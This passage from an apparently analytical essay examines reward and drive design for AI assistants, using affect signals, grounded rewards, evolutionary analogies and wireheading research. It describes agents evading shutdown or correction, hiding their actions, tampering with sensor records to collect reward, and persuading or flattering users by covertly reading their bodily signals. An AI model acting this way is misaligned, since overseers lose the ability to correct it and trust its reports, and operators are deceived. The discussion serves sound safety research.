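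Defenders of vulnerable machines could answer that uncaring ones might do far more harm to people. That answer would be strong if real needs were known to make agents safer, but so far the evidence comes from small simulations. In these, a single term in a formula produced the sharing, and that term works the same way whether or not the agent feels anything. A developer who only wants an agent to respond to an operator's needs can add the term without trying to create feelings, which Man and Damasio's remark about acting "as if" would allow.

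An agent that did suffer would also make things harder for its operator. If the applicant believed that her exhaustion hurt her assistant, she might feel obliged to rest for its sake, or wanting to spare it might give her another reason to hide her tiredness and say she was fine.

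## Do feelings and bodily signals show what an operator wants?

An applicant who tells her assistant that she is fine may still have a quick pulse and a worried frown. On the affectivist view, such signs help an agent work out what she values. The agent must first infer a feeling from the signs, then a goal from the feeling. Several research groups have skipped both steps by training agents directly on people's pulses, faces and brain activity.

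### Agents trained on bodily signals

When people feel threatened, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so each pulse in a fingertip becomes smaller. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used this response to train a simulated car. Four licensed drivers each steered through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. A neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse from the view ahead of the car. A learning agent then drove the maze with the reward

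reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

The task reward was for speed, distance from the start or reaching a goal, and a crash subtracted 10 points. Suppose racing past a wall earns 1 for speed, with a predicted pulse of 0.2, while a slower path earns 0.6, with a predicted pulse of 0.8. If λ is 0.9, the total reward is 0.92 for racing and 0.62 for the slower path. If λ is 0.25, the total is 0.40 for racing and 0.75 for the slower path.

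Agents with a mixed reward learned all three tasks faster than agents with the task reward alone, and they learned to avoid crashes sooner. Intermediate values of λ, such as 0.25, worked best. When λ was zero, the agent stayed safe by barely moving. The predicted pulse also worked better than a simple reward for keeping away from walls, so the network had apparently learned more than distance. But the pulse only encouraged caution, and the agent's goal still came from the task reward. Almost any passenger would want the car not to crash, so the experiment doesn't test whether a pulse can reveal goals that differ between operators.

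Faces can also show what people think of an agent's performance. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 17 people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. They knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not why, so they had no reason to make faces to guide the taxi. A neural network learned to predict the reward from their facial and head movements. On recordings held back from its training, it ranked the three kinds of event better than chance.

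Ten new people then watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than an agent acting at random would have. The network also worked for a robot that sorted cans into a recycling bin. When the researchers averaged the reactions of different observers, the network's ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the six researchers tried to rank the taxi's events themselves from the recorded faces, without knowing which event was which, they put only about 60% of the pairs in the right order on average.

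Cui and colleagues needed to know what the observers wanted in order to check the network's answers, so they paid them by results. The network therefore learned how faces look when a known goal goes well or badly. The observers also had nothing else to watch, whereas the applicant's frown on Wednesday might be about the draft, a message from her daughter's school or a noise outside.

Brain responses are harder to fake than facial expressions. When someone notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a signal called an error-related potential. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past several obstacles. Part of the arm's reward was 1 minus the estimated probability of an error signal. Late in training, it succeeded 39% of the time. An arm rewarded only for success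 and penalized for collisions never succeeded in that phase, and one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded 54% of the time.

However, nobody had watched the simulated arm. During training, Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot make mistakes, so the recordings couldn't contain anyone's opinion of the arm's movements. The experiment does show that an agent can learn from a signal as noisy as those real brains produce.

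In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in 25 people as they watched or steered agents in three simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft. They used infrared light to track blood flow at the front of the brain. Their models distinguished good agent performance from bad better than chance, but most performed poorly on a new person or task. The researchers have not yet trained an agent on the signal.

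### Generated images and chatbots

More recent experiments apply the idea to systems that write text or make pictures. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated images to ten people wearing electrode caps, who pressed a button to say whether each image was satisfactory. A model predicted their answers from the two seconds of brain activity just before each press and was right about 81% of the time. The researchers had discarded trials in which people changed their minds on a second look, which were probably among the hardest to predict.

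The model's output then determined when an image generator should try again. With GPT-4o's generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% for the final image. Part of that gain may come from having more attempts. A fairer comparison would give another group the same number of attempts without using their brain signals.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and tracked their gaze through webcams while the workers questioned language models. Most office workers already have this equipment. A model that used these recordings and the text was right 64% of the time about which of two answers a worker preferred, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, partly because people have to scroll through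 long answers. Both are mostly signs of attention, and a person may read something closely because she likes it or because it looks wrong.

In both studies, the correct answer was whatever the participant said she preferred. A perfect system of this kind would predict her rating without asking for it. That could be very useful to someone who can't speak or type, the use Zhang and colleagues have in mind. In the earlier example, the system would predict that the grant applicant approves of the flattering draft.

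Bodily signals can also help a system change what people think. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupils. Before learning this, participants rated those conversations 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the others 2.33. Across the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

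The chatbot with the data was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The other chatbot was not, so the instructions may explain part of the difference. Either way, an assistant that reads the applicant's pulse to learn what she wants could also use it to persuade her to want something else.

### From signal to feeling

A raised heart rate can come from attraction or exercise, as Sennesh and Ramstead note, and even the person who has it can confuse the two. In a 1981 experiment by White, Fishbein and Rutstein, men ran on the spot for two minutes or for 15 seconds and then watched a video of a woman. The men who had run for longer rated an attractive woman as more attractive, and an unattractive one as less attractive, than the others did. The exercise seems to have strengthened whatever they were inclined to feel. An agent that knew only their heart rates would have learned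 that the feeling was strong, but not whether it was good or bad.

Facial expressions can mislead an agent about what an operator feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that particular facial movements reveal particular emotions. It found that adults scowl in only about 30% of the cases in which they are angry, and that people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Suppose the applicant is angry a tenth of the time, and scowls 30% of the time when she is angry and 10% of the time when she isn't. She would then be angry during only a quarter of her scowls, so an agent that treated each scowl as a complaint about its work would usually be mistaken.

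In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that certain expressions tended to go with certain situations, such as weddings or sporting events, in much of the world. This weakens the claim that faces carry almost no general information, but the researchers didn't ask the people in the videos what they felt.

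Emotions have proved no easier to read from the body below the neck. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and similar responses, and did not find a distinctive pattern for each emotion. Later systems combine several sensors with machine learning and often do well in laboratories. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of this work, reports that their performance falls in daily life, where people move about, take the device off and encounter things that a laboratory excludes. Models trained partly on data from the individual do substantially better than general ones.

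More context also helps. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), experts who examined a wearable-triggered chatbot recommended adding the user's location, activity and sleep to the stress readings. Some also wanted the chatbot to explain what it had noticed, such as a rise in the user's heart rate. The applicant could then reply that she had just run for a bus.

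Bodily signals are therefore better evidence that something has affected a person than of which feeling she has or why.

### From feeling to goal

Even an agent that could identify every feeling correctly would have to decide which ones bear on the operator's goals. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. People usually treat the two as one. Rats, much like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without relying on what the animal seeks out.

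In 1989, Berridge and colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, even with food in front of them, but still showed the normal signs of pleasure when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. In a 1991 experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, but they showed no more pleasure in the taste, and some signs of dislike increased. Berridge and the psychologist Terry Robinson explain addiction in a similar way, as a growing urge to take a drug that a person may enjoy less and less.

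This separation gives an agent a good reason to look beyond choices. If the applicant keeps returning to the news without enjoying it, her browsing is weak evidence that the news is good for her, and a measure of liking could show that she doesn't enjoy it. But craving is also a feeling with bodily effects. *RETRACE* (2026), which tries to detect opioid craving with wearable sensors, reports that craving and stress produce overlapping physiological responses, and that the responses to craving are weaker and vary more. An agent could therefore mistake a craving for stress about the deadline, or treat the craving as a wish it should grant.

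Berridge also distinguishes this kind of wanting from ordinary desires, which rest on beliefs about what will happen. The applicant's wish to win the grant is an ordinary desire. She may feel no pull towards the budget on Wednesday and take no pleasure in it, but still want, on reflection, to finish it.

Feelings at the time can also conflict with feelings about the same event afterwards. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). They asked 32 men to hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. The researchers then asked which trial they would rather repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

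Suppose one participant feels discomfort of 8 out of 10 for the first minute and an average of 6 for the extra half-minute. Adding up the discomfort for every second gives 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. Kahneman explains the choice by proposing that people remember an experience mostly by its worst and last moments. If the discomfort has fallen to 5 by the end of the long trial, the average of those two moments is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one.

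Kahneman calls the running total experienced utility and the later impression remembered utility. An agent with a perfect record of the man's discomfort would choose the short trial for him, and an agent that relied on his memory would choose the long one. The record can't show which choice is better for him. If the applicant's assistant relied on her memory, it could improve how she remembers Thursday night by adding a mildly tedious hour after the worst of the work, although she would sleep an hour less.

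Neither measure covers goals that lie outside experience. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they had done them. In the machine, the applicant could repeatedly experience winning the grant, and every reading of her feelings would be excellent, but her goal would have failed because no money would reach her laboratory.

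People may be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students in a 2010 survey that they were already in such a machine, nearly half chose to stay. But the others would have given up a pleasant life to live in the real world, and an agent that went by their feelings would have kept them in the machine. Feelings can also mislead an agent in more ordinary cases. The applicant submits the form on Friday and feels proud of it all weekend, not knowing that an error in the budget has already disqualified it.

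### Using words, choices and feelings together

An affectivist can accept all of these cases and still want an agent to use the signals alongside other evidence. People say things to be polite, choose things out of habit and feel things for reasons unrelated to their goals. If these errors have different causes, each kind of evidence can correct the others. McDuff and Kapoor's car did best with a mixture of pulse and task reward, and Chang and colleagues improved their predictions by adding attention to text.

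Suppose the agent thinks on Wednesday evening that the applicant is as likely to want to stop work as to continue. It has three observations:

| What the agent observes | Chance if she wants to stop | Chance if she wants to continue | Probability that she wants to stop, after this and earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says she is fine | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| She drifts to the news | 60% | 30% | 60% |
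| Her voice is flat | 50% | 20% | 79% |

Her words alone slightly favour more work. Adding her browsing would still leave the agent unsure, but her voice gives it a fairly good reason to ask whether she would rather finish in the morning. It can ask without deciding that she is lying or that the voice is always reliable.

Multiplying the evidence, as the table does, assumes that the three observations are independent once her wish is known, which is false for the flattering draft. Suppose she praises the draft, chooses it over the other and smiles, and each of these is twice as likely if it is the draft she would want on reflection. If the three signs were independent, they would raise the probability that she would want it from 50% to 89%. But if all three come from her pleasure at being flattered, the second and third add nothing, and the correct figure is 67%. Her feelings can correct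 her words and choices only when whatever distorted those did not also distort her feelings, so combining the three works better against politeness than against flattery.

The combination also can't supply information that all three sources lack. If the applicant doesn't know about the error in the budget, her words, choices and feelings will all indicate that the form is ready, so the agent has to check the form.

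### Rewards from measured outcomes

David Silver, who led the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, propose a way to include such facts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents have learned too much from people's opinions of their outputs and should learn more from the consequences of their actions. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone has to eat the cake to find out whether the recipe works. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on such consequences "grounded".

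A user would state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward to train the agent, based on measurements such as her heart rate, sleep and step count. For someone learning Spanish, the measurement might be an exam result. The user would also occasionally say how satisfied she was, and the network would use her answers to change which measurements counted and by how much.

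For the grant applicant, the network might start with hours of sleep and finished sections. If she complained on Thursday that the sections were poor, it could add the number of budget errors found by a checking program. This improves on following her mood, because the errors still count when she feels good about the form. But a measured outcome may arrive too late. The most relevant one, the funder's decision, comes months after the agent has finished its work.

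Byrnes calls Silver and Sutton's analysis of reward functions "cursory and flawed" in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He gives the example of a penalty for lying. A reward function can apply the penalty only when it detects a lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. Similarly, a reward for the applicant's sleep is really a reward for the sleep her watch records, which the agent could increase by persuading her to lie still with a book. Her satisfaction is meant to correct such mistakes, but the agent can influence that too, for example through flattery, as training on ratings has already shown.

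Silver and Sutton expect people to notice when a reward function has bad effects, and they would let signs of human concern change it before the harm became serious. They don't claim that this guarantees alignment. This approach is reasonable for a fitness assistant, since a week of bad advice usually does little damage and the user can feel the results. It is weaker when the user can't see the mistake or, like the applicant, has only one deadline.

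As another partial answer, a reader of Byrnes's post pointed to the more elaborate rewards that developers of language models already use, in which a second model judges the first one's behaviour against a detailed written specification. Such a judge could reject a plan that aimed at the watch instead of at sleep. But it would have to see the plan or infer it from the agent's behaviour, so it too could penalise only what it detected.

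### The law on inferring emotions at work

Many operators use an agent because their employer provides it. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban covers both selling and using such systems. The only exceptions are for medical or safety purposes, so an employer can't avoid the ban by asking staff to consent.

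The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. These include facial expressions, voice, heart rate and typing rhythm, but not the content of what someone types. The Act's preamble also doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system may warn that a pilot or driver is tired. Under the guidelines, the exceptions to the ban are narrow and don't cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems for detecting burnout or depression among staff.

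If the applicant's university provided the agent, it could look for signs of fatigue in her watch data, subject to data protection law, and could notice that her emails sounded unhappy. It couldn't use her pulse or tone of voice to infer that she was anxious. This distinction is awkward for an engineer because the same pulse may reflect both fatigue and anxiety. The restriction also removes much of the evidence an affectivist would want, in one of the settings where agents are most useful.

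*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect that month, postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and adding prohibitions on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The workplace ban on inferring emotions remains. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so the developer of a personal assistant that uses it has more time to prepare for those duties.

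### A test against later judgements

The dispute is about whether readings of an operator's feelings help predict what she will say she wanted once she has had time to think and knows how things turned out. The closest existing experiment is about regret over social media use. Ahmed and colleagues gave 21 people an 80-dollar smartwatch for a week, logged their phone use and asked them to rate their regret after each of 1,445 sessions. They then tried to use data collected before each session to predict whether the person would regret it more than she usually did.

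Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a more regretted session above a less regretted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Evidence before the session | Same people, other sessions | People new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use | 0.732 | 0.536 |
| Smartwatch | 0.701 | 0.565 |
| Both | 0.740 | 0.555 |

Adding the watch data made almost no difference on average, though the rows don't compare quite the same people because two participants had no watch data. But it raised one person's score from 0.68 to 0.79 and lowered another's from 0.76 to 0.70. When the researchers reduced the watch model to its most useful measurements, they kept step counts and arm movement but dropped heart rate. The watch may therefore have recorded how active people had been more than how they felt.

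Regret correlated much more strongly with how far people overran the time they meant to spend (0.48) than with how long the session lasted (0.20). People reported the overrun and their regret in the same survey, which may have raised the first correlation. The result still suggests that an agent could learn a good deal by asking the applicant, before she opens a news site, how long she means to stay.

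The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because people rated their regret soon after each session, and the models had no access to anything those people had said. A better test would follow several hundred people for a few months through tasks that matter to them, such as grant applications. An assistant would record their instructions and answers, their choices, and their affect, measured by bodily sensors and brief questions about how they felt. At many points it would also record a decision it could make either way, such as whether to send another reminder at ten in the evening.

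Some months later, once the results were known, each person would review the facts of these decisions and say what she would have wanted the assistant to do. The researchers would compare a model that used only words and choices with one that also used affect, testing both on people whose data had not been used to train either model. Both models would need the time of day, hours of sleep and recent movement. Otherwise, the affect model could do better just because its signals showed that it was late. The researchers would also have to score the sensors and the questions separately, since any gain from the questions alone would come from self-report.

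If words and choices predicted 72% of the later judgements and adding affect raised this to 73%, few people would think the gain justified wearing a wrist sensor. If adding affect raised it to 80%, with most of the gain in cases where words and choices disagreed, that would be strong evidence that feelings contain information about goals that the other evidence lacks. The assistant should make its decisions at random during the study, because otherwise it might use the readings to change the judgements it was supposed to predict, as the experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests.

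A later judgement is also a statement, and the cold-water study shows that memory can favour the worse of two experiences. The researchers could reduce this problem by showing people the ratings they gave at the time, and asking again after a few weeks to see whether their answers were stable. Someone who believes that only felt experience matters would still reject this standard. But for an agent that is supposed to serve its operator's goals, the operator's informed and settled opinion of what it should have done is probably the best standard available.

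## Do built-in drives still serve the operator when the agent is highly capable?

Suppose a developer finds a set of drives that works well for the grant applicant, such as keeping her sleep in range and her application on schedule. The developer then gives the same drives to a much more capable system that can write software, deal with the funder and plan months ahead. The old agent could improve her recorded sleep only by suggesting that she go to bed. The new one could also tell her colleagues that she is ill, cancel her morning meetings or edit the record. It has more ways to satisfy the drives, and some of them would do her no good.

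### The argument from evolution

People who expect drives to separate from their purpose often point to human beings. Their argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants.
2. It produced animals with drives such as hunger, lust and care for the young, because animals that satisfied these drives tended to leave more descendants. It didn't give them the goal of leaving descendants.
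3. People became capable enough to satisfy the drives in new ways. With contraception, a couple can have sex without having children.
4. A designer who gives an agent drives because they usually serve its operator is in much the same position as natural selection.
5. A capable enough agent may therefore satisfy its drives without serving its operator.

The first two steps are fairly standard biology. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes evolved rewards as turning distant pressures on reproduction into immediate pressures on behaviour. An animal could hardly learn what to do from how many grandchildren it has, because that feedback would come too late, but it can learn from the taste of food, which is immediate.

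Contraception also shows why capability matters. Other mammals have much the same drives, but they can't invent contraceptives. Someone studying mammals before humans existed would have seen that mating regularly led to offspring, and might have concluded that lust was a safe substitute for the goal of reproducing. A designer who tests drives only in a weak agent could make the same mistake.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Unlike natural selection, a designer can think ahead about what a stronger agent might do. Natural selection also had no way to give an animal the concept of a descendant, but a modern agent may have a usable concept of what its operator wants. Tying a reward to that concept would still require solving the symbol grounding problem.

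Contraception is also only one case. Hunger still mostly keeps people alive, and fear of heights still keeps them away from cliffs. The argument shows that a drive can stop serving its purpose, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does.

### Testing, revising and human concern

A designer can watch what an agent does and change its drives. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes how programmers train an agent, turn it off if they dislike its behavior, adjust the reward or the training environment, and try again. He thinks this explains why so much reinforcement learning works in practice even though reward functions are easy to get wrong. Natural selection also corrects drives, but it takes many generations, and modern contraceptives have existed for only a few. A designer who noticed the equivalent of a falling birth rate could change the agent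 the same day.

Byrnes expects the routine to fail once an agent plans well enough. If the programmers tend to shut down or edit an agent that does something they dislike, a skilled planner will plan around their reaction, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide what it was doing until nobody could easily stop it. People would probably also resist having their goals changed. Few of those who now use contraception would take a pill that made them want as many children as possible.

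Testing also covers only the situations that designers can arrange. Byrnes compares an agent that keeps learning after release to a child who grows up and moves to a distant city. The parents can shape the child's habits at home, but the adult keeps the ones that suit the new life. So the routine is a good reason to trust drives in agents that can't foresee or resist a revision. For highly capable agents, designers would need to get the drives right before the routine stopped working.

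A different reply is that human drives have turned out rather well. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes observes that the brain's reward function leads to compassion and respect for norms "at least, sometimes". People who use contraception generally love the children they do have, and some adopt children who carry none of their genes. The drive to care has persisted even though it is no longer closely tied to reproduction. Human evolution is therefore a warning to a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, but a fairly good result for one who wanted creatures that look after those close to them.

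This gives some support to the kind of social drives that Byrnes wants to copy. But people's concern for others is uneven, and most of the evidence comes from people of roughly equal ability who depend on one another and can punish bad behaviour. A highly capable agent might not need the applicant's cooperation or fear her disapproval, and its drives would be only an approximate copy of human ones. Even if it reliably cared about her, it might decide that she was better off without the grant instead of helping her win it.

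### The optimal reward problem

A difference between an agent's drives and its designer's goals can help the designer, although the argument from evolution treats any such difference as a danger. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the optimal reward problem, in which a designer judges an agent's behaviour by one reward function and must choose a reward function, not necessarily the same one, to build into the agent.

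Singh and colleagues framed the problem in 2009 as a search on two levels. On the lower level, an agent lives in one environment and learns to collect its built-in reward. On the upper level, a designer, or natural selection, compares whole lifetimes and keeps the reward function that leads to the best ones. If F(h) is the designer's score for a lifetime h, the best reward function maximizes the expected value of F(h) across the environments the agent might face.

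One of their experiments put an agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's score rose by 1 for each step on which the agent was not hungry, and water counted for nothing. However, the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and found that this one worked best:

| The agent's state | Designer's score per step | Best built-in reward |
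|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows. The agent did best when its reward for being hungry was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty, although the designer cared only about food. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one included some penalty for thirst. If a reward function rewarded relief from thirst too much, the agent drank so often that it neglected to eat.

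The best reward function captured the need for water, which stayed the same from one lifetime to the next. The agent learned for itself where the food and water were, which changed with each lifetime. A designer could divide an assistant's knowledge in the same way, by building in a concern for sleep and letting the assistant learn about each applicant's project.

In another experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes attractive in itself, so the agent already knew how to open them when food appeared. This is encouraging for the grant agent, whose designer cares about a funding decision that comes months after the work is done.

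### Help for a limited agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked why a different reward should help. In their experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square and couldn't remember which corridors it had checked.

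Sorg and colleagues gave one version of the bird an extra reward for novelty. If it had last taken a particular action in a particular place c steps earlier, the novelty value of repeating the action was 1 − 1/c. An action from 2 steps ago was worth 0.5, and one from 10 steps ago was worth 0.9. Their search then found the best weights for novelty and eating:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × novelty

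So the bird got about six times as much reward for repeating an action after 10 steps as for eating a worm. It nevertheless ate far more worms than a bird that cared only about eating:

| Version of the bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Moving at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating and novelty | 74.5 |
| Able to keep track of where it had looked | 115.3 |

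The novelty reward made up for the bird's poor memory by sending it to places it hadn't visited recently. A similar drive might help the grant agent. If it can plan only a day ahead, the funder's distant decision gives it little guidance, but a reward for returning to neglected parts of the form would eventually lead it to the budget.

The advantage shrank as the agent became more capable. In a version where the bird could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead, the best built-in reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, the designer's own score worked as well as any other reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally. An agent without limits would already do as well as possible with the designer's score, so a different reward could only match it or do worse. An applicant's agent that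 had a perfect memory but was still rewarded for novelty might keep reopening finished sections.

Every real agent has limits, so drives could remain useful for a long time. But the best drives depend on the agent's particular weaknesses, so the developer in the opening example should have searched for new drives after replacing the agent. Keeping the same drives may be less risky when only the surroundings change. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward in a world where the agent's location sensor failed in a dark room, then tested it in a world with a powerful fan. There the agent ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 under a reward tuned to that world and 34 under a reward only for eating. However, the two worlds had a lot in common, and the agent was the same in both.

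All these experiments also began with a score that the designer could compute exactly, such as a count of worms. A developer of assistants doesn't know an operator's real goals, so has no such score. The developer could simulate thousands of careers for an applicant to see which drives served her best, but only if the simulation already contained an accurate account of what she wanted.

### The artificial id

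Singh and colleagues chose rewards for agents that then learned from them. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether useful behaviour can arise when the agent receives no reward for a task. The proposed design borrows Freud's terms: the "id" determines whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, and a language model acts as the "ego", which works out how to do it. In most current agents, hand-written software around the model handles schedules, retries and stopping rules.

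The experiment, published in September 2026, covers only a very small version of the id. A simulated body moves around a virtual Petri dish, where one of two sources starts with food. A simple command pushes the body towards a rough estimate of the food's location, and a small controller adds its own push. In the worlds where the controller uses its sensors, it consists of 20 numbers.

Each controller runs the body until its internal clock expires, and the clock runs twenty times more slowly near food. A mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller then takes over the same body. Controllers that keep the body near food last longer, so they have more chances to leave copies. No controller has access to its clock, and none receives a reward, a score or an instruction to find food. Shkolnikov acknowledges that the survival rule still acts as a fitness measure for the whole population.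 The experiment therefore removes the reward on the lower of Singh and colleagues' two levels and keeps selection on the upper one.

Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel under each condition for 100 controller lifetimes, and repeated every condition with three random seeds. The results are the share of time the population spent near the food over the last 20 lifetimes.

In World 1, the rough estimate was good enough to bring the body close to the food. Selection produced controllers that pushed backward almost constantly, rather than steering with their sensors as Shkolnikov had expected. The push kept the body too slow to update its heading. With the heading frozen, the push and the guidance command together held the body just inside the food region. A constant push that used no sensors worked equally well. A hand-built controller that steered by its sensors did better than either,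 so selection had produced an easy trick even though a better solution was available.

In World 2 the estimate was out of date, so a constant push no longer worked well. The controllers began to use the local signal for the direction of the food. The share of time near food rose from 0.034 at the start to 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 in the three runs, compared with 0.405 for the best constant push and 0.674 for the hand-built steering controller. When Shkolnikov removed the food signal, performance fell sharply, which confirms that the controllers relied on it.

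World 3 tested what happens when something the controllers have learned becomes wrong. At lifetime 50, Shkolnikov either swapped the left and right food signals or moved the food to the other source. Some populations could go on changing through inherited mutations, while others stayed frozen:

| Change at lifetime 50 | Populations that kept changing | Frozen populations |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right signals swapped | Above 0.405 in all three runs | Below 0.01 |
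| Food moved to the other source | 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715 | 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 |

After the swap, the typical controller's response to the food signal reversed. Recovery was less reliable when Shkolnikov fixed the mutation size. One such population stayed near zero in every run, and another reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048.

World 1 reproduces part of the argument from evolution in a controller too simple to plan. Humans needed intelligence to invent contraception, but the backward push required only selection and an opening that the designer had overlooked. World 3 adds a dilemma about whether to freeze drives after release or let them keep adapting. Frozen drives can become harmful when circumstances change, as when an applicant moves to a funder with different rules. Drives that keep adapting can recover, but they adapt towards whatever lets them persist. If users kept the assistants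 that flattered them and cancelled the others, selection would favour flattery.

Shkolnikov acknowledges the experiment's limits. The 2,048 lineages in a run shared a world and a random seed, so each result rests on three independent runs. The experiment used one kind of simulated body and one kind of survival condition. It didn't test a language model, the proposed combination of id and ego, or the safeguards around that combination. Of the nine risks that Shkolnikov lists for persistent agents, the experiment demonstrates two (unintended strategies and behaviour that changes during operation), implies a third (the gradual loss of alignment), and leaves the other six untested.

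### Altering the sensor

The simulated body couldn't change its own sensors, but a capable software agent often could. Suppose the applicant's sleep record shows she is 3 hours short, and the agent's drive is the square of the deficit, or 9. If the agent persuades her to go to bed early, the recorded deficit might fall to 1 hour by morning, for a reward of 8. If it edits the record to show no deficit, it gets a reward of 9 at once. A target range doesn't prevent this, because a false reading can fall within the range.

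In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed this kind of tampering with an imaginary device that they called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent, and the agent can program it to change anything that reaches its senses. They considered four idealised agents, each an extremely good planner:

| What the agent seeks | Would it use the box? |
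|---|---|
| Reward | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| A particular goal | Yes, if faking the evidence of success is quicker than succeeding |
| Correct predictions | Yes, to make everything it sees predictable |
| Knowledge | Not consistently, because its own inventions teach it nothing about the world |

They also calculated how confident the reward seeker must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let p be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent would get without it. Using the box is worth at least p. Ignoring it is worth at most 1 − p(1 − r), which assumes the agent would get full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well needs to be more confident before using the box.

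The analysis assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that cares only about the signal it receives. An agent could instead judge outcomes by its model of the world, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach as the natural way to avoid the problem. Such an agent would predict that editing the record would leave the applicant just as tired, so it would gain nothing from the edit.

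The proposal requires an accurate model, but the same piece argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair answer for obvious errors, but an agent could be excellent at predicting the world and still be slightly wrong about what counts as the applicant being well, so the symbol grounding problem applies here too.

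### Models that game their tests

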